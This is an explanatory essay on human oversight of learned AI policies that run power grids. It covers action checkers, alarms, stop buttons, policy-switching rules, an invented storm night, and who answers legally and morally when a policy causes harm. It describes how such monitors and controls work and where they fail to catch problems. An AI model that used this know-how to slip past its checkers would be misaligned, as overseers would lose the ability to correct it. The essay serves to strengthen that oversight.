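Malik's checker checks only one step ahead, so it can approve an action that causes an overload half an hour later. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller normally simulates ten minutes ahead, but during an overload it also checks whether the grid would survive for 40 minutes without further action. It completed 706 of 764 test runs with this longer check and 688 without it, although 16 runs succeeded only without it.

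The controller's simulations, however long, include planned outages but no sudden ones, so a company would have to add an N-1 check. The simulations also depend on correct measurements. If a power station declares zero output but generates 70 megawatts, as happened during Koster's observations at TenneT, the simulation starts from the wrong state.

A policy can also use up the reserves needed for the next problem while line loadings look normal. Seven of the 764 runs ended because the generators could no longer make the adjustments the grid needed. At the end of runs that failed this way, the generators could typically reduce their output by only another 79 megawatts, compared with 151 in completed runs. Line loadings did not show this shortage, so a checker that measures only line loadings would miss it. The limits should also cover reserves.

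### Switching between policies

Two policies can each be safe and still be dangerous in alternation. Suppose a simplified grid can have overloads in the north and the south. Policy A removes a northern overload in one five-minute step. It deals with a southern one by pushing power north, which causes an overload there twice as large, and then removes that in the next step. Policy B does the same in the opposite direction. Written as rules for the next step, with N and S as the two overloads in percent:

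A: new N = 2S, new S = 0

B: new N = 0, new S = 2N

Suppose the south has a 1% overload. Policy A alone would turn it into a 2% overload in the north and then remove it. But if the control room changes policy after every step, B takes over at that point and turns the 2% overload in the north into 4% in the south. A then turns that into 8% in the north. After five steps, or 25 minutes, the overload is 32%, although either policy alone would have removed it within ten minutes.

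Requiring each policy to run for at least two steps solves the problem, because A can then complete its action before a switch. Control engineers call this minimum the dwell time. For a real grid, engineers would measure in simulation how long each policy takes to settle and set the dwell time above that. The minimum must apply only to switches between policies, never to the stop button.

There also needs to be a margin between the condition for making a change and the condition for reversing it. In Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller, one protective arrangement can start when a critical line reaches 92% of its limit. It normally ends only after the line has stayed below 88% for two steps. With a single threshold at 90%, a line hovering around that level could cause repeated changes.

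Before changing policies, the control room should simulate the new one from the grid's current arrangement. The new policy's admission tests may have started from the default arrangement, while the old policy may have since split several substations. Some switches may also be temporarily unavailable. In the competition, a controller cannot act on the same line or substation again for three steps, so the new policy might have to wait 15 minutes before undoing the old policy's last action. If the simulation shows an overload during the change, the shift lead can delay the change or have operators return the grid to a familiar arrangement first.

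### Alarms and handing back control

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) designed a competition around this problem in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. The AI agents had to run a simulated grid and warn a human operator when they predicted they would fail. The ideal warning came 35 minutes before a collapse. A warning in the last ten minutes counted as too late, as did no warning at all. Warnings more than an hour ahead earned no credit either, because they were not specific enough.

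The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget to discourage constant alarms. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. No real operators took part, so these figures are plausible assumptions rather than measurements.

The best agent completed 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave a valid warning in five of the eight it failed. In the other three, its last warning came ten minutes before the collapse. Late warnings often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line. An agent that issues warnings only after a problem appears cannot give 35 minutes' notice of such a loss.

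The organisers first tried a simple alarm that sounded when one line was out and another was overloaded. Across 24 scenarios, it gave a valid warning in 14 when the controller did nothing but in only 10 when the controller acted, partly because the controller then solved some of the problems itself. Adding a simulation of another line failing, known as an N-1 check, raised those figures to 21 and 13. The alarm should therefore include this check and take account of what the policy can still do. Repeated blocked actions are another useful trigger, since they mean that the policy can no longer find an acceptable action.

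The operator then needs a fallback that does not depend on a learned policy. It might start with a prepared switching sequence or a standing agreement on redispatch, followed by manual operation with the usual contingency analysis. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller, which has no learned decision rule, suggests an automatic fallback is possible too. Leaving the grid alone is a poor substitute. It completed 152 of the team's 764 local runs, or about 20%, while the full controller completed 92%. Those runs included deliberate attacks, so an ordinary night would be easier.

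After a handback, and at regular intervals, engineers and operators should review the blocked actions, alarms and stops. The framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues includes continuous monitoring of the AI and feedback from operators. Reviewers can tighten a limit at once, but a retrained policy should go through admission again.

### An invented night

Suppose a coastal grid company has three approved policies. "Margin" keeps plenty of spare line capacity but switches often. "Steady" rarely switches and relies on redispatch. "Thrift" saves money by running lines closer to their limits, and engineers have approved it only for moderate wind. Forecasters expect a storm at about 02:00.

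At 17:30 the evening shift lead compares 40 simulations of the night, with different wind speeds, arrival times and line failures. The Thrift policy is unavailable because of the wind. Margin causes an overload in one simulation and Steady in four. The shift lead could also use no policy, because enough operators are on duty. At 18:00 the shift lead selects Margin to run until 06:00. The shift lead also forbids switching at a coastal substation, because technicians will not be able to reach it during the storm if a switch jams.

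The night shift lead takes over at 22:00 and confirms the selection after a brief look at the screen.

At 03:10 lightning strikes line 1, and relays disconnect it. Line 1 was carrying 260 megawatts, and 40% of that moves to line 2, which was carrying 290:

290 + 0.4 × 260 = 394 megawatts

Line 2 has a limit of 400 megawatts. The wind is still rising, and the forecast puts the line at 416 by 03:45.

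At 03:15 Margin proposes moving a connection at an inland substation. The action would relieve line 2, but the checker calculates that if line 3 then failed, line 4 would reach 125% of its limit. Engineers allow at most 110% after a failure, so the checker blocks the action. An alarm shows that line 2 is expected to overload, and when. It also shows that redispatch takes 20 minutes, so the deadline for a decision is 03:25.

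At 03:19 the operator stops the policy without asking anyone. The screen lists the six connections that Margin has moved since the evening. The operator orders a wind farm to produce 80 megawatts less and a power station inland to produce 80 more. This lowers the flow on line 2 by 40 megawatts, so at 03:45 the line carries 376 megawatts instead of 416. Operators run the grid by hand for the rest of the night.

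The next morning, engineers simulate the night again. They find that Margin would have solved the problem by switching at the coastal substation if the evening shift lead had not forbidden it. The substation had been available in all 40 simulations.

| Test of command | Where command was real | Where it was nominal |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the use | The evening shift lead could have chosen another policy or none | The night shift lead confirmed a choice without examining it |
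| People set the objectives and limits | The evening shift lead weighed overloads against switching and added a limit for a good reason | Nobody knew how the new limit would change the policy's behaviour |
| People can withdraw the system | The operator stopped the policy and prevented the overload without it | Nowhere, but only because the alarm came early enough |
| People can be named as answerable | The company knows who approved, selected and stopped the policy | The night shift lead's name is on a decision that somebody else really made |

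Two changes would have strengthened human command. The software could rerun the simulations whenever somebody adds a limit, because even a stricter limit creates an untested combination. The choice of policy could also expire at each shift change, with enough overlap between shifts for the incoming lead to compare the policies again. If nobody renews the choice in time, the software should call a supervisor rather than stop the policy abruptly.

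The successful handback also depended on luck. If the overload had been due at 03:30, the redispatch that the operator ordered at 03:19 would have taken effect nine minutes too late. The stop button would still have worked, but the operator would have needed a faster remedy, such as a switching sequence that engineers had tested in advance.

### When neighbouring networks choose separately

Power flows across company borders, so one company's policy changes the conditions for another's. Suppose a line between two networks is at 88% of its limit, and each company's policy proposes, at the same moment, an action that would add seven percentage points. Each company's checker predicts 95% and approves, but together the actions push the line to 102%.

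Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller avoids this among the three regions of its test grid. It starts with the best single action and adds another region's action only if a joint simulation shows an improvement. But one controller monitors all three regions. Separate companies would have to share their proposed actions within seconds, or at least tell each other which policies they have selected.

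Companies could test combinations of policies beforehand. If each company has three policies and the option of using none, two companies have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations and five have 4⁵ = 1,024. Each combination needs many simulated days, so companies could concentrate on neighbours whose actions strongly affect each other.

They could also divide the spare capacity on shared lines. If each company may add at most five points to the line at 88%, its load cannot exceed 98%. Each checker would then block the seven-point action, even on nights when the neighbour does nothing and the action would be harmless. The companies could act independently, but they would need some extra redispatch.

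Air traffic control has a model for this. Neighbouring sectors agree where and at what level an aircraft will cross their boundary, and each controller can choose how to get it there. Carvell and colleagues' exam tests whether agents keep such agreements. In January 2025, Hawk missed one agreed level so badly that it affected two other sectors. But the agreements were fixed in advance, so the exam did not test whether an agent could renegotiate one.

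Grid companies could likewise agree on a range of flow for each shared line and make it an operating limit for every policy. EU rules already require transmission companies to coordinate remedial actions that affect one another, but they can't realistically phone each other before each action when a policy can act every five minutes. Shift leads would have to settle the ranges before their policies start. They would also have to agree on what happens when one company can't keep to its range, including whether its neighbour may demand that it stop the policy.

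## Who answers when a chosen policy causes harm?

If the redispatch on the invented night had come too late, investigators would have had to question the supplier that trained the policy, the engineers who approved it, both shift leads and the operator who stopped it. All of them were in some sense "responsible", but the word covers at least four things:

- Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask.
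- Responsibility, in the narrow sense used below, means having a duty, such as testing a policy before approving it.
- Blame is deserved criticism for failing in a duty without a good excuse.
- Legal liability means having to pay compensation or accept a penalty.

The duty to explain a choice, the blame for harm and the duty to compensate can fall on different people. A shift lead may study good evidence, choose a policy sensibly and still see it fail for a reason nobody could have known. The shift lead has to explain the choice but deserves no blame, and the company may have to pay compensation anyway.

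| Who | What they should be able to explain | When blame would be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The reward, the training data and the simulator | They missed an error that ordinary checks would have found |
| Provider | What it promised and disclosed | It sold the policy without stating its known weaknesses |
| Network company | Why it uses learned policies, and with what staff | It cut the staff or training that safe use required |
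| Engineers who approved the policy | The tests and the limits | They skipped an obvious test or ignored its result |
| Shift lead who selected it | Why it suited the forecast | They had the evidence and disregarded it |
| Operator on duty | What they did once it went wrong | They had a clear warning, time and authority, and did nothing |
| Regulator | Why the rules allowed this use | It knew of a gap in the rules and left it open |

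When so many parties are involved, each may have a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and large firms had this "problem of many hands" long before AI. They also warn against looking only for someone to blame, because there are other gaps in responsibility. People may be unable to explain their decisions to each other or to the public, and those who build or use a system may not see preventing harm as their job. A network company can do most about this last gap, because it opens before any accident.

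### The responsibility gap

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Its argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by describing in the manual what the machine will do. The user then answers for the result if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.

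A machine that learns does not fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the system has changed its own settings since the sale, and the building's operator did not choose those settings either. Such errors are unavoidable because the system learns by trial and error. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly answer for what they do.

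Much of this argument depends on machines that keep learning while in use. The grid policies described above learn in a simulator and then stay fixed, so engineers can test the exact version that will run. But as Matthias also points out, nobody can read a neural network's knowledge directly, and a person may be too slow to supervise a fast system.

Matthias also rejects the reply that engineers can predict such a machine statistically. Knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best does not rule out a particular error. But people often answer for accepting a known risk. An engineer who designs a flood wall for the worst flood in 100 years cannot predict when a bigger one will come, but can explain why they chose 100 years. Engineers who approve a policy that failed on one test day in 300 can explain their decision in the same way.

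The remaining failures occur in situations that no reasonable test would have included. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes the philosopher Daniel Tigard's reply that even these leave no gap in responsibility. Tigard argues that if someone was responsible for the machine's behaviour, that person can answer for it, and if nobody was, it makes no sense to demand that somebody answer. This is a good reply about blame, but it doesn't help anyone injured by the failure. Matthias accepts that society sometimes uses insurance or taxes to share the cost of an accident that was nobody's fault.

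People can also choose to take responsibility, an approach that *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies to doctors who rely on software they cannot check. A network company's board could declare, before the first policy runs, that the company will answer for any failure that nobody can trace. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that responsibility gaps come from how people structure delegation, not from complexity as such. If so, a company can close many of them by assigning duties beforehand.

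### When the nearest person takes the blame

The public often blames someone quickly, and it may be the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began when workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. A relief valve then stuck open. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators relied on another reading, which was misleading. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming human error, although managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

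In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them raised the nose when the aircraft needed to descend. The angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

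Elish notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed takeover can only be the pilot's failure. A contract for a learned policy could shift blame to the operator in the same way. If the supplier promises an alarm 10 minutes before an overload, but the operator needs 20 minutes to arrange redispatch, the policy can meet its specification every time and still leave the operator too little time to prevent an accident.

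Operators do not always take the blame. When a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. When a learned policy causes harm, the blame could fall on either the operator or the software. An operator who sees an alarm, even one that comes too late to be useful, is in a position more like that of the Air France pilots, who were blamed.

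After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the software had also failed to recognise the victim. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that "human-in-the-loop" arrangements can follow the same pattern, moving liability to users while providers disclaim later harm.

Experiments suggest that people make this mistake readily. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), participants assigned more responsibility to a person whose teammate was an AI system than to one with a human teammate, even when they were judging themselves. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping call. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them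 that an AI system cannot legally be at fault. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how this was calculated, some of that blame moved to the victim or the person using the system instead of the company offering it. None of the cases involved infrastructure, but a control room operator also uses the system and could be blamed in the same way.

### Control that leads back to a person

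In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed the tracking and tracing conditions from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to the facts behind people's reasons as well as to the reasons themselves. Good results don't prove that it does. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but only because most of the wolf pictures showed snow. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A grid policy could similarly learn to switch at sunset because the overloads in its training data came in the evening, and it would work well until a new factory moved the peak to noon.

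Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system both to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail this test even when everyone means well. Its programmers may know the machine's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate the machine.

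People can also be responsible for harm because of something they did, or failed to do, earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for deciding to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot who may have to override an automatic system has a duty to find out beforehand whether the system allows it, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible. For a learned policy, the shift lead would have to look at the test results before choosing, and the engineers would have to present them so that a shift lead can find the policy's weaknesses in the time available.

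A choice is harder to explain when no option is best. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses decisions in which the reasons for each option are good but don't decide between them, such as whether to pursue a career in law or music. Naming one advantage of the chosen option then explains little, because the other option had advantages too. On the invented night, "Margin keeps more spare capacity" would be this kind of explanation, since Steady needed less switching. A fuller answer would explain why spare capacity mattered more that night and what the shift lead gave up to get it.

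This complication is another reason to have a person choose the policy, since a person can make the value judgement openly and defend it instead of leaving it hidden in the reward weights.

### A choice or a signature?

Choosing from a policy set can satisfy both conditions if the shift lead understands the policies and expects to answer for the choice. But it also puts one person's name on a decision many people contributed to, and a company could blame that person after an accident.

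*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software gave each person either all six possible actions or only four, two or one of them. People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash, but a choice of two was enough to make people feel about as responsible as those with six.

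In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants who had been able to choose still said they felt responsible in a questionnaire immediately afterwards. Participants could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. They were not trained overseers and nothing real was at stake, but the result is still worrying. If a company padded the list with a hopeless policy, the shift lead might sincerely accept responsibility for a choice that somebody else had made. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and say they should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

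Defenders of policy sets can reply that a signature is better than nothing because it shows investigators where to start. That is true if the investigators then ask what the signatory knew. Defenders can also say that experienced shift leads would refuse a sham choice, but this depends on whether the company lets them refuse and whether they can tell from the screen that the weak policy is weak. A better response is to record enough about each choice for investigators to distinguish a real decision from a sham.

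### The selection record

The record needs seven entries.

| Entry | What it would help to prove |
|---|---|
| Options shown, including "none" | Whether there was a serious alternative |
| Evidence seen, and when | Whether the shift lead could have known about a weakness |
| Reason given, including what the shift lead gave up | Whether the choice followed from that person's judgement |
| Policy version | Exactly which policy ran, so that engineers can run it again |
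| Limits in force, and who set them | Whether the policy failed or a limit blocked its remedy |
| Time available for the choice | Whether a careful comparison was possible |
| Later alarms, blocked actions and overrides | Whether people could intervene, and whether they did |

Some log entries are weaker evidence than they seem. Software can show that a page of test results was open for four minutes, but not that anyone understood it. Shift leads who pick a reason from a menu may pick "weather" every day, so they should write or dictate a sentence instead. With three shifts a day, this adds only three sentences a day for a whole control room, or 1,095 a year, while the policy's own log has to cover 288 decisions a day.

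CISA and its partner agencies state, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." For that log, they recommend timestamps, inputs and outputs, and an identity for the AI that differs from any person's or ordinary program's. Without a separate identity, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the policy or the operator opened a circuit breaker. The agencies also want suppliers to tell customers about signs that the AI may act inappropriately. The selection record should include these notices, because a warning that reached the purchasing department may never have reached the control room.

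The strongest argument against the selection record is that lawyers may use it against the person who wrote it. A shift lead who expects this might always pick the policy that is easiest to defend, even if it greatly increases redispatch costs, or give uninformative reasons. European aviation has the same problem with incident reports, and its rules generally protect staff who report honest mistakes, but not gross negligence or deliberate violations. A network company could adopt that rule for its own discipline, but the rule would not bind a criminal court. The company should also give shift leads access to their own entries and prevent anyone, including managers, from changing them. The record would then protect a shift lead whose screen did not show a known weakness in the policy.

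### Logs and incident reports under EU law

The AI Act requires part of this record. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not require a record of why someone chose one policy over another. Six months is also short for a grid, because a policy's mistake in a January storm may not draw attention until a similar storm comes the following winter.

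A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The provider normally has at most 15 days to report it, but only two if the incident is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The term "irreversible" fits blackouts poorly, since power usually returns within a day. An incident also counts as serious if it kills or gravely injures someone, or seriously harms property or the environment. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect the search for causes. The network company should therefore preserve a copy of the policy before anyone retrains it.

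Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them, but it excludes high-risk systems for critical infrastructure. A household that loses power because a policy favoured another part of the network therefore cannot use Article 86 to ask why. The exclusion makes some sense, because a switching action affects thousands of people at once and a detailed explanation could help an attacker. But it leaves the public dependent on regulators and inquiries for an explanation.

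### Who pays?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

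This partly closes Matthias's gap, because a developer may have to pay for an error even if nobody deserves blame. A network company that develops a policy for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. However, only natural persons can claim, and only for certain harms, such as injury and damage to private property. A factory that loses a day's production has to rely on its contract or on national law. Courts would also have to decide whether defective control software caused an injury in a dark stairwell 50 kilometres away.

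A second law, the AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who claim that someone was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so that October. Each country's own rules therefore still govern claims based on fault.

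In the United States, how much a victim can recover, and from whom, depends heavily on the state. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with an injury worth $100,000 for which the victim is 1% at fault. The victim can recover $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence. States also differ on how they divide damages among several defendants. Under joint and several liability, a defendant that is 1% at fault may have to pay the whole $99,000, while under proportionate liability it pays only for its own share. Joint and several liability could therefore let a victim recover everything from a rich network company even if a small software supplier had caused most of the harm. Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides fault between the developers and deployers of certain automated systems, but only in discrimination cases.

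American courts have also limited who can sue after a blackout. The utility Con Edison was grossly negligent in New York's 1977 blackout, but in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) the state's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs, because the landlord, not the tenant, was Con Edison's customer for that part of the building. So a victim may go uncompensated even when the court knows who was at fault.

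### The inquiry into the Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The Spanish government's committee of inquiry reported in June. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, published the facts in October and a final report in 2026. The inquiries attribute the blackout to a rapid rise in voltage that made power stations disconnect, which raised the voltage further. They do not name an AI system among the causes, and the Spanish committee found no evidence of a cyberattack.

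The Spanish committee attributed the blackout to several parties. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission company, had scheduled ten conventional power stations to help control the voltage that day. One became unavailable the evening before, and the company decided not to replace it for the middle of the day. Several of the power stations that should have held the voltage down did less than the rules required. Some generators disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to. The rules also kept most wind and solar farms from actively controlling voltage, and the Spanish regulator changed this only after the blackout.

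Red Eléctrica defended its planning and said that the power stations had not performed as required. The large generating companies replied that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few of them. Both statements can be true, and one party's failure would not excuse the other's. The ENTSO-E panel's task was to explain the event and prevent another, and it left legal liability to courts and regulators.

A hurried account could easily have made the operators the moral crumple zone by blaming them for what happened. In the half hour before the collapse, they connected lines and reduced exports to calm oscillations in the grid. These were normal remedies, but they also raised the voltage. Investigators described the actions as one factor among many, and asked how much voltage control the operators had available.

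The most disputed human decision was a selection made the evening before, when someone at Red Eléctrica accepted nine power stations instead of ten. To judge it fairly, investigators need to know which alternatives the planners had, what their studies showed and why they considered nine enough. A selection record would contain the same information about a learned policy. But it would not have covered what happened inside other companies' power stations, and the panel had trouble getting complete data from some of them. Network companies would have to agree before an accident on access to each other's records.

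### One overload, three sets of facts

Suppose the shift lead at the invented coastal company selects Steady, the policy that rarely switches, for a weekday in spring. Technicians are working at two substations, and less switching makes their work safer. At 13:30 a line with a limit of 400 megawatts carries 360, and the flow is rising by 2 megawatts a minute as the wind picks up, so it will reach the limit at 13:50. Redispatch takes 20 minutes, so it must be ordered by 13:30. A single switching action could still prevent the overload until 13:50, but Steady does not take it. The line disconnects at 14:06, two more follow, and 20,000 households lose power for three hours. A woman falls in a dark stairwell and breaks her hip.

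The checker did not prevent the overload because it blocks dangerous actions, and Steady proposed none. The selection record shows that the person who chose Steady had a real choice among three policies, had 25 minutes to make it, and gave a sensible reason. The overload alone is not enough to determine who should answer for it.

Engineers discover that the supplier's simulator reconnected every failed line after ten minutes, whereas on the real grid people have to reconnect them. The policy, Steady, had therefore learned to treat losing a line as a minor problem. The company's tests used the same simulator, so Steady passed them all.

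The shift lead must explain the choice but deserves no blame, because nothing on the screen could have revealed the flaw. The developer must explain the simulator and is to blame if an ordinary comparison with real outages would have exposed the error. The approving engineers share some of that blame if they never tried a second simulator. Responsibility can be traced to the people who wrote the simulator and those who decided how to test the policy, though Matthias might see a responsibility gap here. The injured woman may have a claim against the supplier under the new directive, even if every engineer was careful. The supplier could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard for a mistake this simple.

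**The operator never saw a known limitation.** This time the simulator was correct. According to the admission report, Steady reacted too late on 6 of 200 test days, all with fast-rising wind. But the selection screen showed the shift lead only the average result, "97% of days without overload". The shift lead also saw a forecast of rising wind, but had no information linking it to Steady's late reactions.

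The engineers knew about the weakness but did not choose the policy, and the shift lead chose it without knowing. This is the failure of tracing that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. Most of the blame belongs to whoever approved the screen, and to managers if they refused engineers' requests for a better one. The record of what evidence the shift lead saw protects them, because theirs would otherwise be the only name on the decision. It is fair to expect a careful shift lead to have asked about the other 3% of days if the full report was two clicks away and the training covered it, but not if the report was in an engineering archive.

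The supplier's liability depends on what it disclosed. If it disclosed the limitation in its manual, the company will find it hard to call the policy defective, and a claim would more naturally rest on the company's own negligence. If the supplier knew of the limitation and did not disclose it, the missing warning may itself make the product defective.

**The operator ignores a warning.** The screen showed the limitation, and the shift lead accepted it on condition that the operator watch the wind. At 13:20 an alarm warns that the wind is rising faster than in most of Steady's tests, that the line will overload at 13:50, and that redispatch must start by 13:30. The operator acknowledges the alarm but does nothing.

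The operator now has to explain those ten minutes and may well deserve blame, but the log can still change that judgement. If the same alarm had sounded 50 times that month and an overload had followed only once, the operator had learned from experience to ignore it, and the engineers who set its threshold have to explain why they left it there. If a manager had reprimanded a colleague the week before for stopping a policy needlessly, that may have discouraged the operator from intervening. But if the alarm was rare and clear, the operator had practised the response, and no other emergency was competing for attention, the operator has no good excuse.

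Even then, the injured woman would normally claim against the company, since employers in most legal systems are liable for their employees' negligence at work. The shift lead also has to explain whether anyone told the operator to watch the wind, which was a condition of choosing the policy. The record should show this.
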